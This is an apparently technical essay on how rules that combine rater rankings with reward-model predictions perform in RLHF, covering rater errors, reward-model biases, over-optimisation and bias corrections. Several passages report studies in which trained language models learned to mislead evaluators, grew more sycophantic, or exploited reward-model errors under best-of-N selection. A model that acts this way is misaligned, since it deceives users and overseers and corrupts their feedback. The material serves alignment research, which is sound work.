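If these were the only two possibilities, following the predictions would be worthwhile only if they had more than a 56% chance of being right. The mixing rule, which here tosses a coin between following the predictions and using plurality, has a distortion of about 1.4 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second. The shortlist rule chooses A if λ is at least 1.5, so the caution that kept it from benefiting from accurate predictions in the earlier example prevents the mistake here.

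### When the raters are wrong as well

So far, the rankings have limited the damage from a biased reward model because raters truly valued the responses they ranked first. But raters can misjudge a response. If everyone ranks first a confident but false answer that is worth nothing to them, plurality, the Borda count, the first-place rule and maximal lotteries all choose it, and their distortion is infinite.

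When raters rank a false answer highly, a reward model trained on their choices, or on those of similar people, will probably score it highly too. The predictions then agree with the rankings because both contain the same mistake, so neither can be used to check the other. Testing the reward model on more of the raters' choices doesn't reveal the mistake, because repeating it improves the model's accuracy on that test.

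Of the rules described here, only those that sometimes ignore all the input keep a guarantee. The stable lottery rule picks a response uniformly at random half the time. This limits its distortion to at most 2m for m responses, whatever the raters believe, though the random draw looked wasteful when we trusted the rankings. A mixing rule that uses the stable lottery rule as its other half, with p = 1/2, has distortion at most 4m, or 40 for ten responses.

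Milder misjudgements weaken the other guarantees gradually. Suppose the utilities that raters perceive are non-negative and sum to 1, and a rule has distortion D.

1. The rule's guarantee holds for perceived welfare, because raters rank by what they perceive. The response that is truly best therefore has at most D times the perceived welfare of the chosen one.
2. If each response's perceived welfare is within a factor k of its true welfare, the best response may be worth k times what raters perceive and the chosen one only 1/k times.
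3. The true distortion is therefore at most k²D.

Misjudging welfare by a factor of up to 1.5 raises plurality's bound for ten responses from 51 to about 115. But if a worthless response looks valuable to raters, no finite factor covers the error, and the argument gives no bound. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) contains a similar result for voters who give some weight to other people's welfare. Its bounds worsen smoothly as voters' estimates of their own and others' welfare become less accurate.

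### How often raters are wrong, and whether they agree on their mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured misjudgements directly. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the help of a language model's answer and argument. Before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time. After RLHF with a reward model that imitated human judgements on this task, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The language model was barely more accurate than before. When its answer was wrong, evaluators accepted it 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%.

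More raters would make this worse. If every rater had an independent 58.5% chance of being wrong about a question, a majority of 101 raters would be wrong about 96% of the time. *Odds Law* shows more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that their shared circumstances make the average voter less accurate than chance.

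Wen and colleagues also had computer science and engineering students check programs. Two students' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other, but a student's judgement correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their errors had been unrelated, two students' judgements would have correlated at about 0.24, the square of 0.49. The students must have made many of the same mistakes. One likely reason is that they usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program.

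The language models in this study were small, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the exact rates may not apply to current models or to more careful raters. But developers often ask raters for quick judgements of long or technical responses.

Wu's experiment also raises doubt about whether raters have firm preferences to report. Fifty people chose the better of two responses and then explained their choice. In a fifth of cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong. A developer would be unlikely to notice unreliable labels from a reward model's accuracy. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

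People also tend to like responses that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, even though they could harm the participants' judgement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of one language model with different instructions. When a user kept pushing back, a version told to put accuracy before agreement answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

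This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it may seem, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on a separate benchmark. Their participants discussed policy or revised emails, so nobody rated a false answer highly for being agreeable. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate on average. Approval is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy, but agreeable responses aren't necessarily bad.

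### How raters' mistakes enter the scores

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show when raters' liking for agreement biases a reward model. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, so that some responses agree with it and others correct it. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they compute the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If raters' combined choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. This result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model reproduce their bias more precisely.

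A response can win most of its comparisons and still score below the average of its competitors. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of its comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the corrections have a higher average score than it does. A few clearly better corrections can therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement.

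A small bias in the scores can become large in a trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of comparisons come from raters whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style. This shifts an even split to 53% in favour of that style and raises its relative score by 0.12. In the idealised optimum of RLHF, with a weak penalty of 0.1 for departing from the original model, that shift multiplies the odds of producing the style by about 3.3. The numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism applies to any bias that raters share.

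Shapira and colleagues tested part of their theory with best-of-N sampling. They split prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with false beliefs more often in the first group and less often in the second. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF similarly increased both the share of top-rated responses and the amount of misleading language.

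Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is the most likely to share the mistaken belief. If so, using separate raters may reduce the bias, but not for misconceptions that most people hold. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. To apply this penalty, a developer has to know which prompts contain false beliefs, and neither the rankings nor the scores show this.

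### When the responses change

A reward model may also become less accurate because the language model's responses no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1:

error ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training data)

The coverage coefficient C is 1 if the new responses have the same distribution as the old ones, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose one type of response makes up 1% of the training data and the trained model produces nothing else. C is then 10, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 allows an average error of up to 0.5 on the new responses. The error reaches 0.5 if the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on this type and perfect on the other 99% of its data.

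For rules that choose from a list of m responses, C is at most √m if the responses are independent draws from the distribution that the reward model learned from. This is because the probability of choosing any given response is at most m times its probability in a single draw. With ten responses, an error of 0.05 can grow to at most 0.16 on average over prompts. C can be much larger if the prompts or the language model have changed since the reward model was trained.

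Testing on more prompts or sampling more responses doesn't shrink this term. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting preference data closer to the current model's outputs, which reduces C. But the training error in their bound is measured against the true reward, which comparisons don't reveal. If raters share a mistake, their new comparisons will contain it too.

### Which welfare the guarantees protect

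The guarantees always hold for the utilities that raters act on when ranking responses. Whether this is enough depends on what we want from a response. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three AI systems, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If feeling understood is part of what they want, their choice may be correct, and a rule that follows it increases their welfare.

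For advice, welfare often depends on what happens later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the value a person expects right after a conversation from the value they can expect given the actual facts. They trained a shopping assistant on immediate feedback and measured utility by whether the customer's purchase met their needs and how much it cost, with −1 for a purchase that didn't meet them. During training, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. Distortion can't describe this outcome because it assumes that no response has negative utility.

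Liang and colleagues then let the evaluator see a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, and satisfaction and utility rose together. A language model served as the evaluator during training, but human participants in a study also had higher utility and satisfaction with the assistant trained this way. If raters ranked responses after seeing their real or simulated consequences, the rules for combining rankings and predictions could stay the same. The guarantees would then apply to utilities closer to what the advice was worth, provided any simulation was accurate.

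## What biases do reward models show in practice?

The length bonus in the earlier example was made up, but researchers have measured several biases in real reward models. Some compare a model's choices with correct answers, some with human judgements, and some only with other reward models. Of these, human judgements are the closest to what the rules need.

### Length, formatting and confidence

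The best-known bias is a preference for long answers, but some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer (about 171 words), an incorrect answer (about 184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the unpadded answer but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A standard length penalty would therefore make some current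 models worse.

All five models also favoured confident wording. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, every model tended to score the confident one higher.

The tests above use correctness as the standard, but raters may value other things. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with human votes on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, a language model wrote 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

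The models mostly agreed with people about formatting, disagreeing on only about 15% of pairs. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so this strong preference isn't a bias.

Some of these biases probably begin as mild preferences in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified such preferences. In the test pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice but −0.12 with the human choice.

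### Agreement with the user

To measure bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Newer models generally did better than the DeBERTa model, but one from the Allen Institute for AI still agreed with the wrong suggestion 58% of the time. The same model was 99.6% accurate when the user suggested the right answer. This bias is hard to separate from useful information because agreeing with the user is often correct.

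Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models judge a flattering tone in answers to people who had expressed an opinion. The reward models chose the flattering version a little less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore have a similar overall rate to people and still make many errors on individual pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges were clearly biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

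### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of that model's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

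To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap shrank during training, but mostly disappeared only after about 100,000 comparisons. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after the same number. Since all the models were trained on the same comparisons, the remaining difference can't come from the raters, and at least one of the models must misrepresent their preferences. The study doesn't show which one, because it includes no human ratings of the answers. It also used one-word answers, which are very different from the responses that developers usually compare.

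Fein and colleagues found a related bias for or against the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between a response's score and how typical it was of a given model's style averaged only about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

### Uneven fit to demographic groups

A reward model can also represent some groups better than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven older reward models with the answers that 60 US demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. For each question, Elle used softmax to turn a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how close these were to each group's answers. The models tended to fit the same groups best, particularly people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average correlation between two models' rankings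 of the groups was 0.67. Describing a group in the prompt did not overcome the models' biases.

Softmax percentages depend on the scale of a model's scores, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between groups, which all use the same percentages. The result also may not apply to ratings of responses, because survey answers are not model outputs.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests whether a reward model scores the same response differently when only the race or gender in the prompt changes. The model scored the same response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt indicated a white or male person. On its own, this constant difference doesn't affect the choice between responses to one prompt. But the model also gave extra reward to content tailored to the group in the prompt, which can change which response scores highest.

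| Bias | Tied to | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence (Fein and colleagues) | A feature of responses | Correct answers |
| Length, formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | A feature of responses | Human votes on responses |
| Agreement with wrong suggestions (Fein and colleagues) | A feature of responses | Correct answers |
| Inherited values (Christian and colleagues) | A feature of responses | Other reward models |
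| Fit to demographic groups (Elle) | Groups of raters | Human survey answers |
| Race and gender in the prompt (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*) | Groups named in prompts | The same model with a different prompt |

None of these studies measures how strongly people feel, so they don't show whether reward models understate the intensity of one group's preferences, which is the bias that most threatens the rules.

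### Why selection enlarges a bias

A reward model's bias can do more harm than its average size suggests, because the model is more likely to pick a response it overrates when it has more responses to choose from.

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of response:

| Response | Share of outputs | True utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
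| Flattering but useless | 1% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Best-of-N sampling picks a flattering response whenever at least one of the N responses is flattering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Otherwise, it picks an excellent response if there is one.

| N | Chance of picking a flattering response | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
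| 16 | 15% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.89 | 0.25 |

At small N, selection helps because it yields more excellent responses. As N grows, it mostly yields flattering ones, and by N = 256 the selected responses are much worse than unselected ones, even though the average score has risen throughout. Without selection, the scores are only 0.007 too high on average and misorder just 2% of random pairs.

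Choosing the highest-scoring response from a list of ten carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since about 10% of such lists would contain a flattering response. The pooled rule reduces this risk by also requiring some first-place rankings, as long as the flattery doesn't fool the raters.

As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a constant error can't change which response best-of-N picks, so the harm comes from errors that differ between responses. Random errors do less harm than errors tied to a feature of the response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, responses that score two points above average have a true reward that is, on average, one point above average. Stronger selection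 therefore keeps raising the true reward, but by less than it raises the score. If stronger selection lowers the true reward, the errors must have a different form.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and falls during optimisation against a reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

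They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold-standard reward closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the gain peaked at N = 16, it would fall to zero at about N = 4,200. Larger reward models and more data generally gave better results. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early.

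*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same pattern occurs when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found the pattern when the reward came from a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold-standard score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

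Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain in average true reward is at most

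σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts:

1. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K from the original can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data say nothing about any other response, so the gain can't exceed what one would get by picking the best of these.

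Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of this order. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes information, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

One experiment tested whether the best gain from optimizing against a reward model grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train it. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. Smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then used to pick the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192. The best gain in gold score for each amount of data closely followed √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Returns therefore diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going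 from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

In both studies, the gold standard also labels the training data, so the measured loss includes only the part caused by the reward model's errors in imitating the labeller. If human raters share a preference for flattery, a reward model that imitates them perfectly would show no over-optimisation by this measure.

### What corrections achieve and what they cost

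One way to correct a bias is to add training pairs that isolate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the rejected response in existing pairs, rewrote it to add a feature such as length, vagueness or flattery, and kept the preferred response as the winner. Training on these pairs taught the reward models that such features don't make a response better. It worked best for vagueness, where disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. But disagreement increased for formatting and flattery, because the models had not overvalued these features before and the training overcorrected them.

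A simpler option is to subtract a penalty from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with and without a penalty on length. The penalty made its answers shorter but more confident, and its accuracy fell sharply on open-ended trivia questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause. One likely reason is that dropping expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models already favour confidence.

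Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method that removes the overall trend between length and score. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters for best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

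They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the true rewards are known. The outcome also depends on which language model the developer trains. A developer has to examine the responses that the corrected reward model actually selects or produces, and check features other than the one targeted. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

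Other methods change a reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues compared a model's internal activations for long and short answers, took the average difference as a "length direction", and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This approach worked for length and confidence but not for agreement with the user, where every reduction in agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

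*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the final layer of the reward model and chooses which features to correct for each new data set. It limits each adjustment so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount. On pairs in which people had preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, compared with about 37% for two methods that retrain the reward model. This test can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always chose the shorter, plainer response would score very well. After a small Qwen model was trained with one of the corrected reward models, its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 with the original reward model and 274 before training. Claude Sonnet 5 rated these answers slightly better, but no people judged them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time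 Intervention* (2026) also corrects style biases, including those for length and number of paragraphs, in a model that has already been trained.

| Correction | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery |
| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | Answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens | Trivia accuracy fell from 56% to 41% |
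| Removing the length direction (Fein and colleagues) | Average correlation between length and score for the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3% |
| Adjusting the final layer (Liu and colleagues) | Accuracy on pairs where people voted against style rose from 32.8% to 50.8% | A limited loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs |

These corrections all target features of responses. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead addresses differences between groups by constraining the reward model's training, for example by requiring it to predict every group's preferences with similar accuracy. A model that meets this requirement could still understate how strongly one group feels.

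### Why an ensemble keeps the biases its members share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score for each response. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models' errors but do not eliminate it.

Averaging over ensemble members, like averaging over raters, reduces random errors but not shared ones. If every member adds 0.2 to the score of a long response that is truly worth 0.5, the average still puts it above a short one worth 0.6, however many members there are. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, since it lowers both responses' scores by about the same amount. Disagreement between members can indicate random errors, but it won't reveal a bias toward long responses that all members share equally.

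Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons will learn many of the same biases. If they start from the same language model, they will also inherit the same values from it. Using different base models should average out some of those inherited values, but not a preference that every member learned from the raters. Even separately developed reward models may share biases. The seven that Elle tested tended to fit the same demographic groups best.

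## Would a few real ratings do better than predicted ones?

A developer could ask raters how strongly they feel instead of predicting it. If every rater accurately rated every response, choosing the response with the highest total rating would give a distortion of 1. But people find it hard to state utilities, so *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when raters rank all the responses and rate only a few. The paper calls each request for a utility a cardinal query.

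### Rating the top of the list

In their simplest rule, each rater states a utility for their top k responses, and the rule chooses the response with the highest stated total. Its distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k:

1. Let c be the chosen response, b the best one, and S the stated total of c. The welfare of c is at least S, and no response has a stated total above S.
2. The raters with b in their top k have stated their utilities for it, which add up to at most S.
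3. Every other rater prefers k responses to b, so b is worth at most 1/k of the total that the rater stated. Those stated utilities all belong to the m − 1 responses other than b, so they add up to at most (m − 1)S. These raters' utilities for b therefore add up to at most (m − 1)S/k.

With ten responses, the bound is 10 if each rater gives one rating and 4 if each gives three, compared with 51 for plurality. The one-rating method is the first-place rule with real utilities instead of predicted ones, and its bound of 10 equals that rule's consistency.

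The proof doesn't assume unit-sum utilities, although raters must state their utilities on a common scale. Without unit-sum utilities, every deterministic rule that uses only rankings has unbounded distortion, so a single accurate rating from each rater makes a large difference.

### Searching further down the ranking

If utilities are unrestricted, no rule that asks about the same k positions in every ranking can have a distortion below order m/k. The main algorithm of Amanatidis and colleagues improves on this by choosing each question according to the earlier answers. It uses t thresholds:

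1. Ask each rater for the utility of their favourite response, v.
2. Set the rater's thresholds at v divided by m^(1/(t+1)), by m^(2/(t+1)), and so on up to m^(t/(t+1)).
3. For each threshold, find the lowest-ranked response that the rater values at least that much. Binary search needs about log₂ m ratings for this, because each answer halves the part of the ranking where the response can be.
4. Round each utility down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below all of them. The favourite keeps its value of v.
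5. Choose the response with the highest rounded total.

Suppose there are 64 responses and one threshold, which is then v/8. A rater values their favourite at 80, so the threshold is 10. The algorithm then gets the rater's values for the 33rd response (4), the 17th (8), the 9th (15), the 13th (11), the 15th (9) and the 14th (10). These show that the top 14 responses are worth at least 10 each, so the algorithm counts the second to the 14th as 10 and the 15th onwards as zero. This takes seven ratings, including the one for the favourite.

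In general, each rater gives about 1 + t·log₂ m ratings, and the distortion is at most 2m^(1/(t+1)). To see why, split the raters by how much they value the best response:

- **At least their lowest threshold.** Rounding shrinks these raters' utilities by a factor of at most m^(1/(t+1)). Their total utility for the best response is therefore at most m^(1/(t+1)) times its rounded total, which can't exceed the chosen response's.
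- **Less than their lowest threshold.** The best response is worth less than 1/m^(t/(t+1)) of each rater's favourite. All raters' utilities for their favourites add up to at most m times the chosen response's rounded total, so these raters also contribute at most m^(1/(t+1)) times that total.

The table compares a search that uses one threshold with the simpler rule, given the same number of ratings.

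| Responses | Ratings per rater | Bound for the search | Bound for rating the top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 64 | 94 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 128 | 316 |

The search has the better distortion bound only for lists much longer than people normally rank. With log₂ m thresholds for m responses, its distortion stays below 4 however large m is, but each rater has to give on the order of (log m)² ratings. If each rater's utilities sum to 1, raters can instead answer a similar number of questions such as "Is A at least three times as good as B?", which are probably easier than giving ratings.

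### Fewer ratings for long lists

Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, reduce the distortion to order m^(1/k) with k ratings per rater, for any fixed k. If there are fewer raters than responses, n replaces m. This is the best possible order. A version with two ratings shows the idea:

1. Ask each rater for the utility of their favourite response.
2. Choose a committee of √m responses that is approximately stable in the earlier sense, with each rater weighted by the utility they stated. The raters who prefer any one outside response to every member then hold only a small share of the total weight.
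3. Ask each rater for the utility of the committee member they like best, and choose the response with the highest stated total, S.

Raters who like some committee member at least as much as the best response contribute at most √m·S to the best response's welfare, because the committee has only √m members. The other raters contribute at most their share of the total weight, and the total weight is at most mS. There is always a committee for which that share is at most just over 32/√m, so these raters contribute at most about 32√m·S, and the distortion is at most about 33√m.

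For a hundred responses, this bound is about 330, while rating the top two guarantees 50.5. The bound's slower growth matters only for lists of several thousand responses, unless someone finds a proof with smaller constants.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) prove in *Beyond the worst case* that keeping distortion constant as the list grows takes at least on the order of log m ratings per rater. They also study average cases, where utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. In one example, a utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise 0, so usually at most one rater cares about anything. Rankings can't show who that is, and with enough raters, no rule that uses only rankings beats random choice by more than a constant factor. Asking each rater to rate their favourite would reveal the one who cares. But if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, random choice already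 achieves at least half of the best expected welfare, so ratings can add little.

### Real ratings for some responses, predictions for the rest

A developer could also combine the two sources by asking for the true utilities of each rater's top k responses and predicting the others. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that if such a deterministic rule has bounded robustness, its consistency can't be better than order m/2^k. Their example extends the one in which everybody ranks the same response second:

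1. Split the raters into m − 1 equal groups and call one response Z. Arrange the rankings so that each of the other m − 1 responses is in first place for one group, in second place for another, and so on down to place k + 1. Everybody ranks Z next, in place k + 2.
2. The true ratings are 1/2 for first place, 1/4 for second, and so on down to 1/2^k, which leaves 1/2^k of each rater's utility unknown.
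3. The model predicts that the responses in places k + 1 and k + 2 share the remainder equally. If this is right, Z has (m − 1)/(2^(k+1) − 1) times the welfare of any other response.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the whole remainder may belong to the response in place k + 1. Z is then worth nothing, so a rule with bounded robustness can never choose it.

With 64 responses and one rater in each of the 63 groups, the numbers are:

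| True ratings per rater | Predicted welfare of Z | Predicted welfare of each other response | Consistency is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 15.75 | 0.75 | 21 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |

The simplified formula m/2^k gives 32, 8 and 2 for one, three and five ratings, but it leaves out constants. With five ratings, the example no longer rules out a perfect choice when the predictions are right.

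These limits don't guarantee that any rule can reach them. Rating the top five without any predictions ensures a distortion of at most 13.6, and finding rules that use predictions to get closer to the limit is an open problem. The limit doesn't apply to the mixing rule because that rule chooses at random.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Rankings can also be inadequate when there is only one person to satisfy. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the language model that a person prefers overall. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a spelling prompt. Two people would choose the same response on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other cares more about the spelling prompt. Their comparisons are identical,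 so any method must select the same model for both people, and that model is wrong for one of them. Prompts have the same role here that raters have in the earlier examples.

Five labellers indicated the intensity of their preferences by stating how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with a better one. They made more than 25,000 of these judgements, which reportedly took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons.

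They then compared a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that fits the stated amounts with standard DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Test | Comparisons only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that the labeller preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same test, 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
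| Same test, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The clearest gain is in the 401 cases, but the two candidate models differed on only three prompts there. In full training, the stated amounts shifted effort from style to substance but didn't make the model correct more often. A simulation had a stronger result, 50% higher average reward than DPO, but its ratings came directly from the reward model that scored the outcome, so it shows what perfect ratings could achieve.

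Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as one developer's and don't try to combine the preferences of different people. They divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This puts the labellers on a common scale but, like the unit-sum assumption, removes any difference in how much each labeller cares overall.

### How accurate are people's ratings?

Stated amounts are often too high. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, and found a median ratio of stated to actual amounts of 1.35. Irrelevant numbers may also influence amounts. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, students first considered whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those with high numbers then offered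 57% to 107% more than those with low numbers, although they agreed on which of two similar products was worth more. A 2012 replication by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found much weaker effects.

As with predictions, overstating everyone's utilities by the same factor does no harm, and differences between generous and harsh raters average out if generosity is unrelated to what they like. Willingness to pay probably fails this condition in some cases, because richer people can offer more and may want different things from a chatbot.

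Amanatidis and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold if every rating is within a constant factor of the truth. For the rule that uses the top k ratings, an error of up to a factor of f in either direction multiplies the bound by f². With ten responses and three ratings, the distortion is at most 16 if raters are wrong by up to a factor of two. The bound stays below plurality's 51 for errors up to a factor of about 3.5.

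For larger errors, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues suggest treating people's ratings as predictions. The first-place and shortlist rules then apply unchanged, and under unit-sum utilities they limit the damage from bad ratings as they do from a bad reward model.

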